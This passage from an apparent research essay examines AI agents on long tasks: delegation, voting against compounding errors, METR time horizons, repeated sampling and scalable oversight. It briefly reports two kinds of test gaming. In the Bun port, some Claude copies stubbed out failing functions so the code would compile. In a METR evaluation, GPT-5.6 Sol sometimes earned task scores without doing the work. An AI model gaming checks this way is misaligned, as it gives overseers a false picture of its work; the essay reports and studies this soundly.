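GPT-5 scored zero on the last task because the documents were far too long for it to read at once. The lists in the first task did fit, so it failed there because it did not work through them. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, which is too many to write about one by one, but a program can easily loop over them.

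The first row is the best evidence so far that several levels of delegation can help, but it rests on only 20 questions. More than half of the improvement came from the ability to write code, before any sub-calls were added. The third row peaks at depth 2. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, one level of sub-calls lowered the score on questions about code from 66 to 56. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reports models that made needless sub-calls, took far longer and produced badly formatted answers.

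*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally defines a model that calls itself on subproblems and receives only their answers. If a call never returns, the whole computation has no defined result. This happens, for example, when Hugh passes every question on unchanged. In practice, researchers stop the process after a fixed number of steps.

### One agent or several

Developers also build teams of models that plan, criticise or debate with one another. A team usually does more computation than a single model, so it may perform better for that reason alone. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require several linked facts, a single agent did at least as well as a team in all three model families tested.

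The paper explains this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Z be the correct answer, X the original material and M a message that one agent writes about X. If the next agent sees only M, then

I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; X),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. A summary can lose clues to the answer but can't add any. This is what happened to the "kids" and "brats" in Ebert's review. The theorem concerns the information that is present, though, and a limited reader may not be able to use it all. GPT-5 had the entire list in front of it and scored 0.1, while a system that handled the list in pieces scored 76.

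Teams seem to help most where a single agent is weak. *PACE* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues, who compared 260 configurations on six sets of tasks. The benefit of a team shrank as the single model got better, and teams did worse than the single model once it could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks alone. *PACE* also cites Ferreira and colleagues, who found that debate between models often did no better than a majority vote among separate answers when both methods generated the same amount of text. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that anyone who proposes a team for work with users should have to show that it helps.

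Results differ when a computer can check each piece. *WybeCoder* (2026) has models write programs together with proofs that the programs work. With GPT-5, a system that split the proofs into subgoals kept making good use of extra calls to the model until about 1,200, when starting a second, independent attempt became better. For agents that worked through the task in sequence, a second attempt became the better choice after about 22 calls.

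### The Bun port

The largest example so far of work divided among AI agents is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

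Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun's original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the port took 11 days in May 2026. About 50 workflows (automated loops that hand out tasks and collect the results) ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. At public prices the computation would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

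Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then had Claude turn the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, the workflows processed all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for bugs without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a fourth fixed the bugs. Within the first two minutes of the full run, copies that shared a folder were undoing one another's work, so Sumner banned the commands that caused this.

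When the copies had translated every file, none of the code worked. The compiler, the tool that turns Rust code into a runnable program, listed about 16,000 errors, and the workflows divided these among the copies. The next step was to run Bun's own tests, which make over a million checks. They are written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did, and eventually every file passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

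The tests were probably decisive, but nobody repeated the port without them, so their contribution is hard to measure. The copies spent about eight of the 11 days fixing errors that the compiler or the tests had found. Each copy started with a specific failure to repair, while the 41 relay players had only a wrong program and many notes. The old code also gave Claude an exact description of what to build, already divided into files.

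The automatic checks weren't enough. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when he saw problems like this, so a person who understood the whole program was supervising the division of work.

There is outside evidence that the port works. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, a popular Anthropic product that runs on Bun. But the port also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. One involved a list of file names that Bun keeps in blocks. The original code set the block size to 2,048, but the translation used a placeholder of 64, with a comment that a later phase would fill in the proper value. No later phase did, so Bun could hold about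 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million. Bun still passed every test, but real projects then ran into the limit.

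## What more time achieves for AI systems

The copies of Claude that translated Bun could keep working for 11 days because the compiler and the tests showed them most of their mistakes. An agent that can't find its own mistakes is more likely to ruin the work the longer it continues.

### How errors build up

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, one wrong step spoils it, and an agent gets each step wrong with probability 1 per cent, independently of the others. The agent's chance of finishing correctly is

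0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004 per cent.

Now let three copies do each step and carry on from the majority answer. In the worst case, copies that go wrong all give the same wrong answer, so the majority is wrong whenever two or three copies are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.000298.

The chance of finishing rises to (1 − 0.000298)^1000, or about 74 per cent. With five copies, at least three have to be wrong at once:

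10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985.

That gives a 99 per cent chance of finishing. Five times the work has turned a chance of 1 in 23,000 into near certainty.

All of this assumes that the copies make mistakes independently. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to get the same steps wrong. If every copy makes the same mistake on one step in 1,000, a 1,000-step task has only a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of containing no such step, and more votes cannot raise the success rate above that. Voting makes errors more likely on any step that each copy gets wrong more than half the time. If each copy is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 68 per cent of the time.

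### Machines built from unreliable parts

The person or system that counts the votes may also miscount them. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what happens if every part of a machine can fail, including the parts that correct errors.

Take a component that receives three signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs the majority, but outputs the opposite with probability ε. If each incoming signal is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the outgoing signal is wrong with probability

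η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A machine can feed these outputs into another layer of such components, then another. With ε at 1 per cent, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent and stays there through any number of layers. With ε at 20 per cent, it climbs towards 50 per cent, where the output is no better than a coin toss. To find the boundary, set η′ equal to η. Apart from η = ½, the solutions are

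η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))),

and for components that are right more often than not, these exist only if ε is at most 1/6. Von Neumann's own design for a whole computer needed much better parts, with an error rate below about 0.7 per cent. In 1991 Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for one standard type of circuit with three-input components.

This is a true threshold. A machine whose parts have an error rate just below it can run a computation of any length, though it needs extra parts to do so. If the error rate is just above it, the machine will fail on long enough computations. As with Deutsch's copied sticks, the correction works because the signals can take only a few separate values. The threshold is the closest thing in mathematics to the sharp one that some people expect for minds, but being below it only makes a machine more reliable at carrying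 out a computation that someone has already designed, not better at working out what to compute.

Christiano wanted a similar effect in iterated amplification, and called it *reliability amplification*. If one member's mistake can spoil a team's result, the team fails more often than a single member does. If each copy of a system fails once in 1,000 tasks, a team of ten copies fails about once in 100. A majority vote among three such teams fails about three times in 10,000, so the next system, trained on their work, can start out more reliable than the last. But if each copy fails once in 100 tasks, a team fails nearly 10 per cent of the time and the vote fails 2.6 per cent of the time, so each round makes the system less reliable. The break-even point for teams of ten is roughly one failure per copy in 300 tasks.

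Counting votes is also harder when the answers are essays or plans, since two good ones almost never match word for word. Christiano's version used approval voting, in which copies judge whether proposed answers are acceptable. A reader objected that the method assumes a small chance of failure on every question, and that it makes failure more likely on questions most copies would get wrong. For those questions, Christiano proposed the security amplification described earlier, which breaks them into simpler ones.

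### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) later applied voting to a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for 20. In earlier tests, leading models could write out the moves for five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

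Meyerson and colleagues gave each call to the model a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and has only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

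1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

This approaches 1 as k grows if p is above a half, and 0 if p is below it. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives about a 35 per cent chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three gives a 99.9 per cent chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle a thousand times longer would need only one or two more votes on each move. Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and got every move right.

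To check for shared errors, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves in a trial and found none that it got wrong both times. They also noticed that very long or badly formatted answers were a sign that the model had become confused, so they discarded those answers instead of repairing them. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

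A few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately chose it to test how well a model carries out clear instructions, separately from whether it can think of a method. The experiment shows that accumulating errors need not stop an AI system from finishing a long task if someone has supplied the method and divided it into steps that the model usually gets right. The division is essential because when each call has to make many moves, whole sequences must match before they count as the same vote, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Nobody knows how to divide the search for a new theory into steps like these.

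### Success rates and the length of a task

The usual measure of how AI systems cope with long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, where length is the time human experts need. To estimate it, METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is one half.

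A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works on it. The agent may finish in ten minutes or use far more computation than a person could follow. The horizon therefore doesn't directly show what the same agent would do with more time.

It does tell us something about how errors build up. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work that the task would take a person. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50 per cent horizon h is a half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is

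S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

In Ord's model, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third as long as the 50 per cent horizon, the 90 per cent horizon a seventh and the 99 per cent horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first data, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80 per cent horizons are between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50 per cent horizons, a somewhat larger gap than Ord's model predicts.

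Ord took the constant failure rate as a sign that a long task consists of many parts, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would put their success rate at 6 per cent for six-hour tasks and 0.4 per cent for 12-hour tasks. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20 per cent. (Ord's essay gives the predicted rates as 12.5 and 6.25 per cent, which understates the contrast.) He warned that people's apparent advantage could be an illusion caused by combining people of different abilities in one curve.

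In February 2026 he changed his mind about the agents. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k),

in which the failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the rates fall. The table shows what these values of k imply.

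| Length of the task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If people and agents had the same 50 per cent horizon, people would do worse on short tasks but much better on very long ones. That would fit the view that people recover from their mistakes and so can use almost any amount of time. It would also fit if the risk of failure merely varied between tasks. Suppose an agent never fails at half of the tasks, and on the other half has a constant failure rate with a half-life of one hour. Its overall success rate is 75 per cent on tasks that take one hour, 63 per cent at two hours, 53 per cent at four and just over 50 per cent at eight. Its failure rate per hour appears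 to fall almost to zero, but the agent doesn't become more reliable during any task.

Zhao's November preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), proves that horizon curves can't distinguish these explanations, however precisely the curves are measured. Repeating the same tasks can help, because if tasks differ in difficulty but the failure rate within each is constant, succeeding twice at a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once at a task of length 2t. When Zhao checked this against METR's records, two successes were more common than this predicts for many of the best models. In the older of METR's two data sets, this counted against a falling failure rate for all five leading models. In the newer one, it did so for most leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The results could mean that mistakes compound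 within a task, or just that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI.

The repeated runs also show that agents' errors are correlated. According to Zhao, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, METR's runs of one model on one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. On most tasks, a given model therefore either succeeds consistently or fails consistently, at least in METR's conditions, and a vote among whole attempts would change few results.

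Companies' records of their own work show a similar mixture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would have cut the success rate to about 21 per cent. Differences between tasks could explain the slower decline, since success was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a model to users.

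### Where the measurements run out

METR's 50 per cent horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

The recent values are very uncertain. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. If an agent solves nearly all the shorter tasks, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to one half depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR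 stressed on Twitter how noisy the figure is.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes got the score for a task without doing the work. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

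The human times are uncertain too, and some are guesses because nobody completed the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Multiplying the human time by the same factor also doesn't always make a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

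METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), uses new tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

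The tasks that matter for oversight are often more like these than like coding puzzles with automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons for real work are much shorter than METR's and are growing more slowly. His comparison mixes different kinds of task, so it can't show how large either gap is, but it does make it risky to infer from METR's curve that agents will soon handle year-long research projects.

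### Trying again

An agent that usually fails can also start again. The agent in the first example completes the 1,000-step task once in about 23,000 attempts, so each success would take an average of about 23 million steps. Voting with three copies takes 3,000 steps per attempt and about 4,000 per success. Starting again is much less efficient, but it works without knowing how the task divides into steps, as long as someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

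Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far this goes with language models. They sampled many answers to each problem and recorded *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. If an attempt at problem i succeeds with probability pᵢ, then after n attempts the expected coverage is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

over all the problems. One test used real faults in open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model that solved 15.9 per cent of them in one attempt, covered 56 per cent in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent in one.

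Coverage often rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, in some tests over four such increases. If the model had the same 15.9 per cent chance on every problem, coverage would rise much faster, and 250 attempts would solve practically all the problems. A problem with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 92 per cent chance of being solved within 250 attempts, so most of the 44 per cent that the model never solved must have been much harder for it than that. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this spread in difficulty explains the pattern. The chance of still having failed at any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but there are always some problems with a tiny chance of success, and these make the average improve slowly.

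The universality hypothesis depends on whether a model's chance of producing the right answer is tiny or zero. In the crudest sense it is never zero, because a model that picks its words at random could produce any text, including the right answer. Repeated sampling is then a kind of Levin search, in which the model's probabilities determine which answers tend to come early. This makes the model universal on the loose reading of "enough time", as long as there is a way to recognise the right answer.

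Brown and colleagues had such a check for code and formal proofs, where a computer can test every answer. Without one, the user has no way to choose among the 250 answers, and taking the most common answer works only on problems where the model already tends to be right. An imperfect check limits what extra attempts can achieve, because they produce wrong answers that pass as well as right ones. The evaluators in Christiano's groups would face the same difficulty. In 2024 Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested this limit on programming problems whose tests miss some mistakes. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, and no number of attempts could raise their accuracy to what a sufficiently strong model achieved on its first attempt.

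Researchers later also asked whether training gives a model new abilities or only makes it quicker to use those it has. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when both were given many. This suggests that the training mostly reduced the number of attempts the models needed for problems they could already solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved some puzzles the original had failed at in every attempt. But the original might still have solved those puzzles with more than the few hundred attempts it was given.

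### Giving one system a larger budget

Open mathematical problems are a good test of what extra time can do, because nobody can have memorised the answers and a computer can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, allows one attempt per problem and stops it after $300 of computation or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68.

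Astra has reportedly solved five of the problems across all of Epoch's attempts, including those outside the official rules. If so, at least three of its 66 official failures came from running out of budget or bad luck, not from being permanently stuck. People and AI systems together have solved 17 of the 68 problems since Epoch chose them. The remaining failures are hard to interpret. Epoch warns that writing a proof in Lean adds considerable work to finding it, and when a system stops at $300, we can't tell whether another $300 would have helped.

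METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, is the most direct comparison of what people and AI systems do with extra time. It gave both the same seven machine-learning research problems, such as making a program run faster or training a better small model. Each problem had a numerical score that could keep improving. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, and the best agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

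With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick progress at first because they could write and test code much faster than a person, but they gained less from each extra hour. They did best when METR split their time into many short attempts and kept the highest score, so most of their gain from extra time came from further tries and little from building on earlier work. The experts' 32-hour score was also the best of several separate attempts, so neither side worked on one problem for 32 hours without a break.

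The models in that comparison are two years old and far weaker than today's. METR hasn't published a follow-up that gives people and current models the same problems at a series of matching time limits. Its November update has harder and longer tasks, but a horizon curve shows how performance changes with the length of the task. Evidence about universality would have to come from experiments like RE-Bench, which keep the task fixed and vary the time allowed.

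### What a universal agent's curve would look like

If an agent is universal over a class of tasks, its chance of having solved any given task in the class approaches 100 per cent as it spends more time, though for some tasks the chance may stay close to zero for centuries first. For an agent below the threshold, the chance levels off below 100 per cent on at least one relevant task. If an agent makes independent hour-long attempts that each succeed with probability p, its chance of having solved the task after n hours is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 100 per cent if p is above zero and stays at zero otherwise.

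A universal agent with unlimited time to check and redo its work would have a flat line near 100 per cent on METR's type of plot, however long the tasks were. Both of the curves that Ord used instead fall to zero as tasks get longer, even with the low value of k that Hamilton found for people. These curves describe agents that can't revise an answer after submitting it.

The stricter form of the hypothesis needs a different plot, with the best solver's time for each task on the horizontal axis and the agent's time on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. An agent that is never more than k times slower than the best solver stays at most a fixed distance above the diagonal however hard the tasks become, while one that is universal only in the loose sense drifts further above it. On this plot, RE-Bench's agents started far below the human experts because they reached modest scores much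 sooner, but they became slower than the experts at around eight hours.

Researchers usually report an average over many tasks, which hides the curves for individual tasks. For example, an agent might solve ten of 100 tasks within an hour, 20 within ten hours, and ten more with each further tenfold increase in time. It would solve the last one after a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, and would therefore be universal over these tasks. A second agent could have identical results for the first 11 years, solving 60 tasks in that time, and then never solve another.

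## Why the hypothesis is hard to test

The two agents just described get identical results for 11 years, although only one of them is universal. A longer experiment would separate them, but no experiment is long enough to separate every such pair. The difficulty comes from the logical form of the claim that an agent A is universal over a class of tasks T:

for every task x in T, there is a time t within which A solves x.

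A single counterexample refutes a claim about every case, such as "every swan is white", and a single example proves a claim that something exists. The philosopher John Watkins called claims that combine the two "all-and-some" statements, and observation alone can neither prove nor refute them unless the class of cases is finite. The claim that an agent can solve every relevant task, given enough time, is one of these. A century of failure at one task doesn't refute it, because the agent may succeed next year, and 10,000 solved tasks don't prove it, because the agent may be stuck on the next one. A universality threshold is even harder to establish, because every agent above some level must be universal and every agent below it must be stuck on something.

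The stricter form of the hypothesis is easier to test, as long as someone fixes the number k in advance. Suppose k is 100, and a team of experts can solve any problem of a certain kind in a day. If an agent with the same information hasn't solved such a problem after 100 days, it has failed the test. If k weren't fixed, defenders of the hypothesis could then raise it to 1,000, which would make the test pointless.

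### What a refutation would need

Refuting the loose form requires a relevant task and an argument that no amount of time would be enough to solve it. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, because every diagonal move ends on a square of the same colour. Watching the bishop make a million moves without reaching a black square wouldn't prove this. Christiano's proof about the random function uses the same kind of argument, since after each round of amplification the group knows no more about the long strings than before.

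We can in principle check whether a machine with limited memory will ever finish a task, but the check soon becomes too long to run as memory grows. A machine with n bits of memory, fixed rules and no new input has at most 2^n states. If it hasn't finished after 2^n steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. With 20 bits, the check takes about a million steps, but with a kilobyte, the number of steps has 2,467 digits. If the machine can write on unlimited paper, there is no such limit on the steps needed.

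Nobody can yet argue like this about people, because nobody knows the rules by which a mind moves from one idea to the next. Nor can we tell what a species is capable of learning from what it has done so far, since no human had started on quantum physics for most of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. Yet most of us are sure that a dog could never do physics, because no dog has ever started on it.

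### Ways to misread a result

People often decide which tasks are relevant after they know who can do them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that feats of memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence but are trivial for a machine. A defender of human universality can likewise call a task irrelevant once people have failed at it. If nobody ever learns to predict tomorrow's share prices, the defender can say there was no pattern to find, and may be right. Publishing a list of tasks in advance, like Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems, prevents this.

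Lack of knowledge can also look like lack of ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology questions to people with little training in the subject, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those who could use only the internet scored about 5 per cent overall, and their scores hardly improved with more time. An agent that could never solve the questions would show the same pattern. But biologists also start as novices, and some of these people might do well after several years of study.

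When agents lack a relevant fact, the more intelligent one sometimes does worse. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner points to banknotes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note. After 12 rounds, a sensible player will say "yes" again, not knowing that the questioner shoots anyone who says it in round 13. Someone too dull to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive.

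The relevant time spans are usually too long to test directly. Suppose a universal agent would solve some task once in 1,000 years on average. To rule out that success rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 3,000 years of failures. They could instead run 3,000 copies for a year each, but this works only if many short attempts are as good as one long one, which is part of what they are testing. Measurements based on METR's tasks already become unreliable at 16 hours.

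Judges can't reliably mark answers they don't understand. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted online a claimed proof, more than 500 pages long, of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Six years later Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two experts in the field, reported what they considered a fatal gap. Mochizuki rejected their objection, and a journal published the proof in 2021. A test of whether a person could prove the conjecture would still have had no agreed result after nine years.

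A judge can sometimes check an answer without following how someone reached it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for such checks that depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge carries it out wrongly. Researchers can measure both rates on questions with known answers, but they have to assume that the rates stay the same on questions nobody can understand.

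Finally, when an agent stops improving, the cause may be its tools or instructions. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) mentions Kate Allatt, whom people believed to be in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on any test that required speech. Similarly, GPT-5 could hardly compare the pairs in a list until it could write code and call other models.

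Training in using a tool also matters. Participants in a trial of AI help for beginners in a biology laboratory had four hours of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) acknowledges that beginners more skilled at using AI might have achieved more, and that the trial can't distinguish this from the possibility that written tests overstate how useful the AI is.

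### Why a threshold is harder to see than a trend

The table compares two imaginary agents. Given t hours per task, the universal agent solves a fraction 1 − 0.5t^(−0.1) of the tasks, and the limited agent solves 0.8 − 0.3t^(−0.2), which stays below 80 per cent however large t is.

| Hours per task | Universal agent | Limited agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 61% |
| 100 | 68% | 68% |
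| 1,000 | 75% | 72% |
| 1 million | 87% | 78% |
| 1 billion | 94% | 80% |

On a test with 200 tasks, chance alone can move a score by about six points in either direction, so testers could not tell these two agents apart after 1,000 hours per task, about half a year of full-time work. Both would seem to be making slow, steady progress. Testers would have to continue for roughly a million hours, or 114 years without a break, to see the difference.

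Comparing agents of different ability doesn't avoid the problem, because agents just above a threshold may need enormous amounts of time. Similarly, a rocket launched at 99.9 per cent of escape speed climbs for nearly four months before falling back, if we ignore the Sun and Moon. For the first day, it is hard to tell from one that will never return. If all the agents in a test have the same short time limit, their scores may rise smoothly with ability even if there is a sharp threshold.

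An improvement in reliability can also be mistaken for a new ability. Because errors build up, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time almost never completes a 100-step task. At 99 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A graph of these success rates seems to show a sudden new ability, although the agent is only making fewer errors per step.

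### Tests of universal intelligence

A score that covered every possible task would seem to be what a test of universality needs. Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent A as

Υ(A) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(A, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(A, μ) is the reward A can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score because it can do nothing else.

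This definition can't serve as a practical test, since no program can calculate K for every environment. Testers could try a sample of environments, but Legg and Hutter compare this to checking whether a sequence is random. The digits of pi pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, yet a short program can print them. Similarly, an agent could pass every test in a sample and still be unable to solve a task outside it.

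The weights create a further problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) calculate in *Measuring universal intelligence* that about 16 very simple environments, with descriptions of at most four bits, carry about 95 per cent of the total weight. By the same calculation, all environments above 20 bits carry about a millionth of it. An agent that was perfect up to 20 bits but could never solve anything harder would therefore get almost full marks.

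Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose a test that starts with easy environments and makes them harder and faster as the examinee succeeds. They call it universal because it should work for any person, animal or machine. The test would measure how far an examinee gets in the time available, so it wouldn't settle whether the examinee would ever stop advancing, given more time. A simplified prototype failed to rank people clearly above some standard learning programs, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that it did not measure intelligence properly.

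### Weak models that catch up

Another test is to amplify a weak AI model and see whether it catches up with a stronger one. *AI Data Analysis* (2026) tried this on 126 questions about data. GLM-5.1 got between 48 and 54 per cent right alone and 81 per cent with amplification, slightly more than the 77.8 per cent its successor, GLM-5.2, got alone. But amplification also raised GLM-5.2's score, to 91.8 per cent.

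With help, the weaker model beats the unaided stronger one by only about four questions, which could easily be chance. When both have help, the stronger model leads by about 14 questions. That gap would count against universality only if it persisted no matter how much extra computation the weaker model received. Repeated runs help most on questions where a model's answers vary. The weaker model's answers varied on 26 per cent of the questions, compared with 9.5 per cent for a strong model.

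The model must also recognise a good answer when it produces one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that repeating the comparison can turn a slight ability to choose the better of two answers into a reliable one. As with other kinds of voting, this fails if the model chooses correctly half the time or less, even if the right answer is always among the candidates.

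A more informative experiment would measure how much more computation the weak model needs to match the strong one as tasks get harder. If it always needs about 50 times as much, that supports the stricter form of the hypothesis. If the factor rises from 50 to 5,000 and then to 500,000, the weak model may be nearing a limit on what it can solve, or it may be universal only in the loose sense.

### Sandwiching experiments

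*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes *sandwiching* experiments, in which researchers choose a task that an AI model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get good results from the model without help from the experts, whose performance or judgement is the standard. If the non-experts reach that standard, they have found a way to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

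The first results were encouraging. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable model did better than both the model alone and people without it. But *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and found that on factual questions, people did best when they talked to the model least. It suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

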